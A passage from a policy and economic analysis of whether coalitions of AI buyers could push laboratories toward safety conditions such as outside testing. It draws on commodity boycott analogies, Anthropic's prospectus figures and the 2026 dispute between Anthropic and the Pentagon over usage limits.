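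Rachael Garrett, the senior author of the published cattle study, argues in a University of Cambridge summary that importers should buy beef from companies that are trying to improve, rather than avoid whole countries, because buyers who leave lose their power to change anything there. AI buyers face the same choice between leaving and staying with conditions attached. In the oil market, buyers have left on a large scale.

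### Russian crude oil

Few groups of buyers have withdrawn as much demand from a single seller as European buyers of Russian crude oil did after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In 2021 Russia exported about 4.7 million barrels of crude a day, and European countries bought roughly half. After the invasion, many European companies voluntarily stopped buying. The European Union then banned imports by sea from December 2022 but exempted pipeline imports, which mainly benefited Hungary and Slovakia.

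Other customers bought nearly all of the Russian crude that Europe stopped buying. Russia supplied about 2 per cent of India's oil imports before the war in Ukraine and more than a third by 2023. China, already Russia's largest single customer, also bought more, and the two countries together eventually bought more than four fifths of Russia's crude exports. Europe bought more from the Middle East, the United States and other suppliers, including some oil that had previously gone to Asia. Russia exported about as much crude in 2023 as before the war, so quantity leakage was close to 100 per cent.

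Western governments wanted to reduce Russia's income but keep its oil flowing, because they feared a worldwide shortage. The G7 countries therefore allowed their companies to ship and insure Russian oil for other buyers as long as it sold for no more than $60 a barrel. Because the policy was meant to keep the oil flowing, steady export volumes are weak evidence that an embargo designed to stop it would have failed.

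Revenue followed a different path from volume. Before the war Urals, Russia's main export blend, sold for within a few dollars of Brent, the international benchmark. The gap widened to more than $30 in the spring of 2022 and again in January 2023, then shrank to less than half of that within about a year. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the benchmark price is $80 and a seller exports 100 barrels, half of them to a coalition that then leaves:

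| Discount on every barrel | Revenue | Revenue leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None, before the coalition leaves | $8,000 | n/a |
| $30 | $5,000 | 25% |
| $12 | $6,800 | 70% |

In both cases, the seller loses $4,000 of revenue when the coalition leaves and then recovers $1,000 or $2,800 of it, while the number of barrels stays the same. These figures are only a rough guide to Russia's losses, because oil shipped to China from Pacific ports sold at much smaller discounts, and part of the discount on Urals paid for longer voyages. Russia also earned more from oil in 2022 than in 2021 despite the discounts, because world prices were higher.

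The discount probably shrank from $30 to $12 because new trade took time to arrange. Russia and its customers assembled a fleet of old tankers outside Western control, and Indian refiners got used to handling Urals. An AI laboratory that lost a coalition's business might similarly have to offer steep discounts at first and much smaller ones a year or two later. If so, a coalition has the most influence soon after it stops buying.

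Outside pressure can widen the discount again. In October 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, which exposed their foreign customers to penalties. Some Indian refiners cut their purchases, and by the end of the year the discount on Urals was above $20. A private coalition cannot threaten outside buyers with penalties as a government can.

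### Eggs from cage-free hens

Egg buyers can ask for a change that farms make hen by hen. In the mid-2010s, McDonald's and about two hundred other American food companies pledged to buy only cage-free eggs, with most pledges due by 2025 or 2026. To meet all the pledges, farmers would have had to keep roughly two thirds to three quarters of the country's laying hens cage-free, up from about a tenth at the time.

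By 2025 the cage-free share had passed 40 per cent. McDonald's met its American target early, while several supermarket chains missed or postponed theirs. The large egg producers built barns for customers who wanted cage-free eggs and kept caged hens for everyone else.

Such a split would defeat a condition that binds a whole company, but it does little to weaken a cage-free pledge. Suppose a tenth of hens are already cage-free and buyers of 30 per cent of all eggs pledge to buy only cage-free. Even if all other customers switch to caged eggs, farmers still have to move another 20 per cent of all hens out of cages. Beyond the existing supply, any increase in pledged purchases requires more cage-free hens. No threshold has to be crossed, so buyers who keep their pledges achieve something even when others do not.

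State laws, as well as the pledges, contributed to the shift to cage-free eggs. California has banned the sale of eggs from caged hens since 2022, and several other states have passed similar laws. The evidence for the pledges' effect is also weaker than for soy or cattle, because it consists of hen counts with no comparison group.

A coalition of AI buyers that asked only for product-level conditions, such as stricter filters, would likewise get results in proportion to its size. Testing would not scale in this way, because a laboratory cannot test only part of a model to match the coalition's share of the market.

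### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Buyers' share | Sales mix | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon soy | 90% of Amazon trade | Little change | 35% less clearing on suitable land; perhaps half offset elsewhere |
| Amazon cattle | 66% of cattle slaughtered in three states | Some ranchers changed buyers or sold through other farms | No average effect by 2014; 15% less clearing by 2018 from the stricter agreement |
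| Russian crude | About half of exports | India and China replaced Europe | Volume steady, price lower |
| American eggs | Pledges for two thirds or more of hens | Producers serve both kinds of buyer | Cage-free share up from about 10% to over 40% |

Among the first three cases, production changed most where coverage was highest. Coverage matters largely because it determines how much buying capacity remains outside the agreement. Soy traders outside the moratorium would have had to grow tenfold to buy the whole Amazon crop. But China and India were already importing around 16 million barrels of oil a day from all sources, so the 2 million or so that Europe stopped buying was a modest addition.

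Ease of resale also mattered. A tanker can change its destination at sea, and a rancher can walk cattle to the next farm, but a soy farmer on newly cleared land in a remote district may have had only one or two traders within reach. AI resembles oil in this respect, but a laboratory can keep the coalition's business by changing its product. Russia's oil companies did not have that option under the embargo.

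The circumstances that produced the 66 and 90 per cent shares also affected the results, so these figures do not establish that the threshold lies between them. A few exporters dominated Amazon soy, which made high coverage possible, and their dependence on foreign customers gave them a reason to comply regardless of coverage. Prosecutors chose slaughterhouses with a history of illegal clearing, and the meatpackers that signed were acquiring plants in regions where deforestation was already high, so the cattle agreements started with harder cases. Even with 90 per cent of the trade covered, the soy moratorium reduced clearing sharply in some districts and not measurably in others, depending on whether anyone was checking.

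## AI market data: who could replace the coalition's spending

Soy traders outside the moratorium could not have bought the whole Amazon crop, but India and China easily took the oil that Europe refused. For AI, the best evidence of how much outside buyers could take is Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, issued before the company sold shares to the public that month. It is probably the most detailed account of a leading laboratory's customers. Comparable figures for OpenAI and Google are scarcer.

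### Anthropic's customers

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. At the third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, the figure used for annual sales below.

Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none exceeded 10 per cent, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the filing. Their share is probably falling, since the top five accounted for 21 per cent of third-quarter revenue.

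Over the year to September, about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent of revenue. Around 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Rijo adds that more than 1,900 customers spent over $1 million and about 250 spent over $10 million.

To account for a fifth of Anthropic's sales over that year, a coalition would have needed to spend about $7 billion. The five largest customers would be enough by themselves. The other large customers spent at most $18 billion in total, an average of about $1.5 million each, so a coalition without the top five would need around 4,700 average members, or fewer if it recruited the biggest of the rest. The 900 agencies in the GovAI Coalition would have to spend nearly $8 million each to reach the same total.

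Most of Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. About 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months came from usage charges, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than three months' sales. Sacra cites a Forbes report that one customer, the legal software company Spellbook, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product.

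Anthropic is trying to change this by offering lower prices to firms that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Firms that accept cannot easily threaten to leave. But the discounts show that Anthropic will accept lower prices in return for commitment, so a coalition's offer of long contracts would have some value to Anthropic.

A coalition's share of revenue can overstate its leverage if its members buy through a cloud company. About 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through distributors such as Amazon and Google, according to a Chinese news report on its filing, 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* says that Anthropic counts the full amount billed as revenue, including the cloud company's cut. Losing a dollar of these sales therefore costs Anthropic less than a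 dollar.

### Defence and foreign buyers

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full $200 million, spent in a single year, would equal 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's current annual sales. Anthropic would need 68 such contracts to replace a coalition that accounted for a fifth of its sales. Military demand may have grown a good deal since 2025, but the hypothetical laboratory that filled nearly half of its gap with one defence contract was much smaller than Anthropic is now.

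However, governments can affect a laboratory's revenue in other ways. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that government actions and attitudes towards the company could reduce its sales, disrupt its business and harm its reputation. A laboratory might therefore loosen its safety limits for a defence ministry even if the ministry's purchases contribute little to its revenue.

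Foreign customers are a far larger group. They supplied about a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or roughly $1.5 billion. If their share has stayed the same, they now spend over $20 billion a year, and a 60 per cent increase would replace the spending of a coalition that accounts for a fifth of sales. However, in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) warns that orders from the American government could push foreign customers towards models made in their own countries. Many foreign buyers are also ordinary companies that could join a coalition themselves.

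### Consumers and other firms

Consumers could use much more computing capacity without paying much more for it. Subscriptions, including some business plans, supplied 21 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If a coalition left, Anthropic could raise its subscribers' usage limits the same day. That would use the spare chips, but it would raise revenue only if it attracted new subscribers or persuaded existing ones to upgrade. To replace a fifth of its sales with standard subscriptions at $20 a month, Anthropic would need 57 million new subscribers, which is more than the total number of smaller customers it has today.

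Other firms are most likely to replace the coalition's spending. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much in September as they had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. If a coalition that accounted for a fifth of sales left, the remaining customers would have to spend a quarter more to fill the gap, which would take a little over three months at that rate.

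But most of that growth would have happened anyway. It replaces the coalition's spending only when a chip shortage would otherwise have limited the growth. Anthropic's managers might still worry less about losing customers while total sales are rising, even if the loss is real.

Company spending may not keep rising so fast. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies' growing concern about the cost of AI. It cites the consultancy Bain, which surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that AI had not delivered the expected value. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the concern about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 per cent in the quarter after the article appeared.

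EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives figures for less scrupulous customers, those Anthropic had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. They spent between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion over nine months. Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement might reduce its growth, but did not estimate by how much.

These customers are not necessarily dangerous, since a firm can break commercial terms without using a model to harm anyone. Their current spending would not replace a coalition's, because the laboratory already receives it. But a laboratory that had just lost a lot of revenue would have more reason to put off enforcing its terms. If it did, the coalition's departure would have made the laboratory's conduct worse, even if it attracted no new customers.

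### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI depends more on consumers than Anthropic does. Sacra estimates that more than 1 billion people a week used ChatGPT in August 2026. In October 2024, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Bloomberg that about three quarters of the company's revenue came from paying consumers. That share has probably fallen as OpenAI has sold more to companies, but a coalition of firms would still account for a smaller share of OpenAI's sales than of Anthropic's.

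Google is harder still for AI buyers to influence. Advertising made up about three quarters of its parent Alphabet's $350 billion revenue in 2024, so Google could pay for AI development from advertising for many years. Its Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, and Google can also put its models into Search, Android and its office software.

If coalition members moved from Gemini to Claude, Google would recover some of the lost revenue, because Anthropic would spend part of their money on Google's data centres. Google owns part of Anthropic and is one of its largest suppliers of computing power, with a commitment from Anthropic of at least $121.3 billion. The threshold model leaves out this revenue leakage because the replacement customer is a rival laboratory that has accepted the coalition's conditions.

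### Estimates of demand elasticity

Published estimates of how AI use responds to price differ by a factor of more than ten. The lowest comes from *State of AI* (2025), by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues. The study covers 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text in which AI companies measure use) from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Models priced 10 per cent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07.

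*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Its preliminary estimate of the short-run elasticity is just above 1.

The two results differ largely because they measure different things. Better models usually cost more, and developers use them heavily because they are better. A comparison across models therefore makes buyers look almost indifferent to price, even if each buyer would use more of a given model if its price fell. The lower figure describes how use varies with price across models, so it does not estimate the effect of a price cut.

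The higher figure may be too high for the leakage formula because, when one model becomes cheaper, some of its additional use comes from rival models, so total AI use rises by less than use of that model. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that some new models on OpenRouter mainly took users from existing ones, while others mainly attracted additional use. Many applications also used several models at once, which makes switching easier both for members who want to leave a laboratory and for outside buyers who might replace them.

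Leakage depends heavily on the estimate of demand elasticity. If a coalition has a fifth of the market and the supply elasticity is 1, quantity leakage is 5 per cent with a demand elasticity of 0.06 and 47 per cent with one of 1.1. If supply is instead fixed, vendors facing the lower demand elasticity would have to cut prices by 98 per cent to sell the spare capacity, which none would do. At the higher elasticity, a cut of 18 per cent would be enough, but vendors would recover only 8 per cent of the lost revenue.

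Anthropic attributed a revenue reduction of about $600 million between the second and third quarters to new model prices and contractual discounts, while use grew strongly. Because new models and lower prices arrived together, it is impossible to tell from these totals how much of the extra use was due to price.

If the estimate of just above 1 is roughly right, a laboratory that has to cut its price to find replacement customers will recover very little. A coalition should therefore worry most about customers who would buy the spare capacity at the current price.

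### How scarce computing capacity is

Anthropic seems to have plenty of other customers who could replace the coalition's spending. In a November 2026 survey by Futurum, 62 per cent of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work. These companies already have contracts and working software, so Anthropic could sell them the capacity a departing coalition had used almost at once.

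The survey counts the companies that would buy more but does not measure how much more. If those companies account for 62 per cent of sales and each would buy 20 per cent more at the current price, their unmet demand is about 12 per cent of sales. If each would buy only 5 per cent more, it is about 3 per cent.

Anthropic's costs also suggest a shortage. EconoTimes reports that the company arranges long-term computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and rents more expensive capacity at short notice when customers or researchers need more. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, about half its computing bill, and made an operating loss of $567 million.

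If a coalition leaves, Anthropic could limit its losses by ending the most expensive of these short-term rentals, which would save more than the average cost of serving a customer. Suppose serving a dollar of sales costs 40 cents on average but 60 cents on rented chips. Anthropic would then lose 40 cents of margin on that dollar instead of 60, which raises the threshold just as revenue leakage of one third would.

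### Fixed commitments and investors' money

Anthropic's long-term contracts help the coalition. By early November, the company had committed to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, half of it before 2031. Payments due in the 12 months after September total $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn notes that Anthropic owes much of this money regardless of how much customers use its services.

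A company with such large fixed costs cannot easily shrink to match lower demand. It has a strong reason to keep its existing customers, but also to sell any spare capacity to whoever will pay. Quantity leakage could therefore remain high even in the long run, while lower prices would reduce Anthropic's revenue and hurt it badly. For a coalition that wants to change how laboratories behave, the lost revenue matters more than the quantity leakage.

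Investors could cover lost sales for a time, so a short boycott could not force Anthropic to comply by running it out of money. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its operations had generated $6.6 billion in cash over the previous nine months. If a coalition that accounted for a fifth of sales left and nobody replaced it, a year's lost revenue would be about a tenth of that reserve. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), valued the company's September share sale at about $81 billion, though some of this may have gone to existing shareholders selling their own shares.

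But if investors expect a loss of sales to last, the company's value can fall by many times the annual loss. In May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 20 times its annualised revenue, which Futurum Group put at about $47 billion. At that ratio, a lasting loss of $1 billion a year would reduce the company's value by about $20 billion. Investors would react much less if they expected other customers to replace the lost sales soon, so a coalition's effect on the share price, like its effect on sales, depends on how replaceable its spending is.

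### What complying would cost

Even at $1 billion a year, a deliberately high figure, outside testing would cost Anthropic little compared with its sales. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies a margin of about 85 per cent. If the entire third-quarter computing bill, including research, counted as the cost of serving customers, the margin would be 42 per cent. Testing would therefore take 1.7 to 3.5 per cent of the margin. It would also cost less than half of what Anthropic would give up in a year if its third-quarter price cuts and discounts continued.

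Delaying new models could cost a developer more. Models no more than six months old supply over 80 per cent of Anthropic's current revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Sacra observes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift their work as new releases change which is better at a task. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to its rivals'.

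If a laboratory releases a new model every 26 weeks, testing delays each one by six weeks, and a fifth of outside spending moves to rivals during the delay, the laboratory would lose roughly 5 per cent of its outside sales. With a delay of three weeks, close to the longest access that GPT-5's outside testers had, it would lose about 2 per cent. These estimates assume that customers come back as soon as the new model appears.

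Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give buyers outside the coalition an alternative to the leading laboratories. The Chinese company Moonshot released a very large one, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and American providers such as Fireworks run it in the United States without keeping customers' data. Cursor, which makes coding software, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Moonshot model. If the leading laboratories all accepted a coalition's conditions and slowed their releases, some outside buyers would probably switch to such models, so the laboratories would still lose some outside sales.

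Coalition members would also need to know when the software they buy is built on such a model. In November 2026 Anthropic released a research prototype called FlashProve, which can prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. It could help buyers check which model they are using, but Anthropic has no plans to deploy it.

Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus gives some idea of which conditions Anthropic would find burdensome. He concludes that it is willing to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, but will slow the development of its most capable models only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is a commentator's interpretation, but it fits the threshold model well, because evaluators cost little and need not delay a release much,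 while slowing down alone would lose the company customers to rivals.

Anthropic will host embedded evaluators anyway, so a coalition that asks for them may only reshuffle buyers among laboratories. Anthropic also has good commercial reasons to refuse a request to slow down. A coalition could instead demand evaluators from the laboratories that do not have them, and make any demand to slow down conditional on all the leading laboratories accepting it.

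### Three hypothetical coalitions

These figures make it possible to estimate thresholds for Anthropic. Suppose three coalitions of different sizes ask for outside testing before every release, under the following assumptions:

- Testing costs 3 per cent of Anthropic's total margin (k).
- Delays cost it 5 per cent of its outside sales (d).
- All members leave if it refuses, and every sale earns the same margin.
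- Waiting customers would buy capacity equal to either 12 per cent of sales or none, at full price. Anthropic cannot replace any other lost sales.

The smallest coalition consists of 900 public agencies that spend $1 million each. The middle one consists of large companies outside Anthropic's top five customers. Such companies supply about half of Anthropic's sales, and those in the coalition account for a third of that spending. The largest coalition adds the top five customers to the middle one.

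| Coalition | Share of sales | Loss from refusing, with queue | Loss from refusing, no queue | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agencies | 1.3% | 0% | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| Large companies | 17% | 5% | 17% | 7.2% |
| Large companies and top five | 42% | 30% | 42% | 5.9% |

Losses and costs are shares of the total margin. The agencies are too small to succeed whether or not customers are queuing, and the largest coalition is big enough in both cases. The middle coalition succeeds only when there is no queue, because the threshold is 19 per cent of sales with waiting customers and 8 per cent without them. It could therefore fail during a shortage of chips and succeed after new data centres open.

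If Anthropic expects members to withdraw only half of their spending, the thresholds rise to 36 and 15 per cent. The largest coalition would still succeed, but it includes the five biggest customers and could fail if one or two of them left.

A coalition demanding that Anthropic slow down alone would need to be much larger. If Anthropic lost 30 per cent of its outside sales by slowing down, the threshold would be 35 per cent with the queue and 25 per cent without it. Even these figures may be too low, because a laboratory that fell behind might never win those customers back.

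The same companies would have less influence at OpenAI. If businesses supplied only a quarter of its revenue, as in 2024, a coalition with a third of business spending would account for 8 per cent of sales. If OpenAI had the same costs as Anthropic and no queue, the coalition would barely succeed, and it would fail if there were a queue of even 1 per cent of sales. If businesses now supply half of OpenAI's revenue, the same coalition would account for 17 per cent of sales, which would put it in much the same position as the middle coalition at Anthropic.

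## Disputes in which AI customers left or set opposite terms

The disputes between AI laboratories and their customers in 2025 and 2026 show how quickly customers can switch laboratories and laboratories can find other customers. They do not test a coalition that sets safety conditions, because no group of AI buyers has yet withdrawn its spending to make a laboratory safer. In the largest dispute, the buyer wanted fewer safety limits.

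### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

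In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and gave the company three days to accept.

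Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. According to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, no American company had received the label before. Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

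The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of the Pentagon's own business. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, while its annualised revenue was about $14 billion, according to Particle News, so the Pentagon supplied less than 1 per cent of its sales. But Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had together invested billions in Anthropic and also supplied the military, so The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) warned that the ban could be disastrous. The formal letter that followed was narrower, and Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Defense Department contracts.

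Hegseth was trying to add other buyers' spending to the Pentagon's, which would put a larger share of the seller's sales at stake and leave fewer outside buyers to make up the loss. A private coalition could add other buyers' spending only through its own suppliers.

### The customers who hesitated

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about continuing. At a hearing in March its lawyer described three of them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports, and the court's order later described a fourth:

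| Customer | What it did | Sum at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Financial services company | Paused negotiations | $50 million |
| Financial technology company | Halved its contract | $5 million of $10 million |
| Pharmaceutical company | Asked to end its contract 10 months early | Not given |
| Partner serving the Food and Drug Administration | Switched to a rival's model for that work | Part of a multi-million-dollar annual contract |

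WIRED put the paused contract at $15 million, not $50 million. Even with the higher figure, the two sums in the table total $55 million, about 0.4 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time. Anthropic had a strong incentive to show the court its worst losses, so few large customers had probably left by then. But big companies take longer to change suppliers than the less than four weeks the ban had been in place.

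Anthropic's forecasts were much higher. It told the court it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total loss in 2026 could reach several billion dollars. Insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) spoke of tens of billions over the coming years. These estimates came from people who wanted the measures lifted, and they remain untested because a federal judge in California suspended the measures on 26 March.

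Fewer customers acted than complained, which gives laboratories a reason to doubt a coalition's threat to leave. In this dispute, most firms had not left within the first month, even though the government was pressing them to.

### The rivals that took the defence work

OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic within hours of Hegseth's decision, and Google and xAI also moved to take on classified work. On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their technology on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", DW reported. The companies were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI) and a startup called Reflection. Oracle joined them a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

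The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms* concludes that if an AI company limits military use, the Pentagon will replace it with one that does not. The agreements support this conclusion for contracts, but replacing the technology took longer. Claude was deeply integrated into the Maven Smart System, one of the military's main AI tools, and insiders cited by Axios thought rival models might need months to come close to matching it for warfare.

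The government also kept dealing with Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April, according to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA began to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Evidently, a buyer can quickly replace a vendor for most purposes and still return for a product that no other vendor sells.

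It is unclear whether the rivals gave up any safety limits to win the work. Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in these contracts. OpenAI said its agreement included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as theatre in a leaked memo. If the rivals would have accepted the Pentagon's terms anyway, the result was reshuffling, in which the Pentagon got vendors that suited it, Anthropic kept its two limits and sold to other customers, and no laboratory changed its conduct.

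The dispute also exposes a weakness in the threshold model, which assumes that a laboratory's managers care only about money. Dropping two contract terms would have cost Anthropic almost nothing directly, while refusing put billions at risk. The company told the court it refused because giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Managers who think this way might accept a coalition's conditions even if its share was well below the threshold, or reject conditions they thought wrong even if its share was well above it. Anthropic's managers may also have expected a refusal to please staff and other customers, which would make the financial sacrifice smaller than it looks.

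### Anthropic's sales afterwards

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion by early June and continued to grow in the third quarter. Investors valued the company at around $900 billion at the time of the Pentagon's May agreements. The Pentagon was too small a customer for this growth to show that a vendor can replace a large buyer. All contracts with government agencies together made up less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to its prospectus, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

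The growth also had other causes. Companies everywhere were spending more on AI, and Google, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon, was also gaining users rapidly. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so it could resell any capacity a departing customer gave up. The refusal also brought it publicity. The court order of 26 March stopped the broadest measures before contractors had to choose.

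Anthropic's revenue grew so fast that its sales figures cannot show how much more it would have earned without the dispute. If a customer that supplied a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in February had then left, the same amount of spending would have made up only 3 per cent of revenue in June.

### Where the litigation stands

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, which led to two cases. Anthropic has won one and, so far, lost the other. On 27 August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The judge also found that the designation under the first law was unlawful and that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban on contractors, described in the order as a secondary boycott. The Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said that an appeal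 was likely.

Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in the federal appeals court in Washington. The court refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

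For now, then, the Pentagon may refuse to use Claude, but it may not forbid its contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

### The federal "any lawful use" clause

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a similar term for civilian contracts. Its draft clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies, but would not have required vendors to retrain their models.

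Four civil liberties groups, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026), argued that the two requirements contradict each other, because much of what a model refuses to do results from its training. They thought that vendors would have to supply answers regardless of the risk, and that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law has not caught up with what AI can do. The groups supported privacy protections but feared that the draft's restrictions on vendors' staff reviewing government data would make it harder to notice when a system malfunctions. They predicted that the clause would remove safeguards and drive responsible companies away from government work.

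The clause that GSA issued in the autumn is milder than the draft in at least one respect. It requires only "reasonable efforts", whereas the draft required systems to be truthful, neutral and nonpartisan. That change concerns political neutrality, so it is not evidence that GSA dropped the licence for any lawful purpose. Hegseth's order for Pentagon contracts is separate in any case.

A laboratory could satisfy such a clause and a safety coalition at the same time if the coalition asked only for outside testing or better protection of model weights. The conflict arises over limits on use. Suppose a coalition demanded that a laboratory let no customer use its models for mass surveillance. A laboratory that agreed would be in the position Anthropic was in that February, and would have to add the loss of government business, g, to its cost of complying:

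s > (k + d + g) ÷ (1 − L + d)

With k and d at 5 per cent and revenue leakage at 50 per cent, the threshold was 18 per cent of sales. If the laboratory loses only its federal contracts, worth 1 per cent of its margin, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. If the government also deters contractors and the total loss is 15 per cent, the threshold rises to 45 per cent. For Anthropic in February, 15 per cent would have been about $2 billion a year. The California ruling makes the larger loss less likely if it survives any appeal.

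Federal terms can also reach laboratories that have no government contract. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes an Energy Department clause on "unbiased AI" that binds subcontractors at every level. Main contractors also have reason to pass requirements on, because they can be liable for false statements about what they supply. A software company that sells to both a federal agency and a coalition member could therefore receive opposite instructions about the same model.

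But the government sometimes wants more caution. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Tillipman expects agencies to make participation a condition of doing business, as they did with security standards for cloud computing. OpenAI said it would take part, and Anthropic welcomed the order. Tillipman suggests that the companies had seen how defying the government hurt Anthropic.

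If the scheme works as intended, a coalition that asks only for outside testing may be requesting what laboratories already do for the government, a more powerful customer. It could ask for public results instead. The government will set its test thresholds in secret, and officials reportedly told the civilian office that had been testing models to stop publishing its assessments while they carry out the order.

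### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT began urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers objected to a $25 million donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife made to a political committee that supports President Trump. They also objected to the immigration agency ICE using a recruitment tool built on OpenAI's technology. The campaign grew much larger after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal at the end of February.

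The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app about four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Downloads of Claude rose by about half that day, and Claude soon topped the chart of free apps in Apple's American app store. The campaign's organisers counted more than 1.5 million participants within days, but their count included people who had only signed up on the website or shared the campaign's messages.

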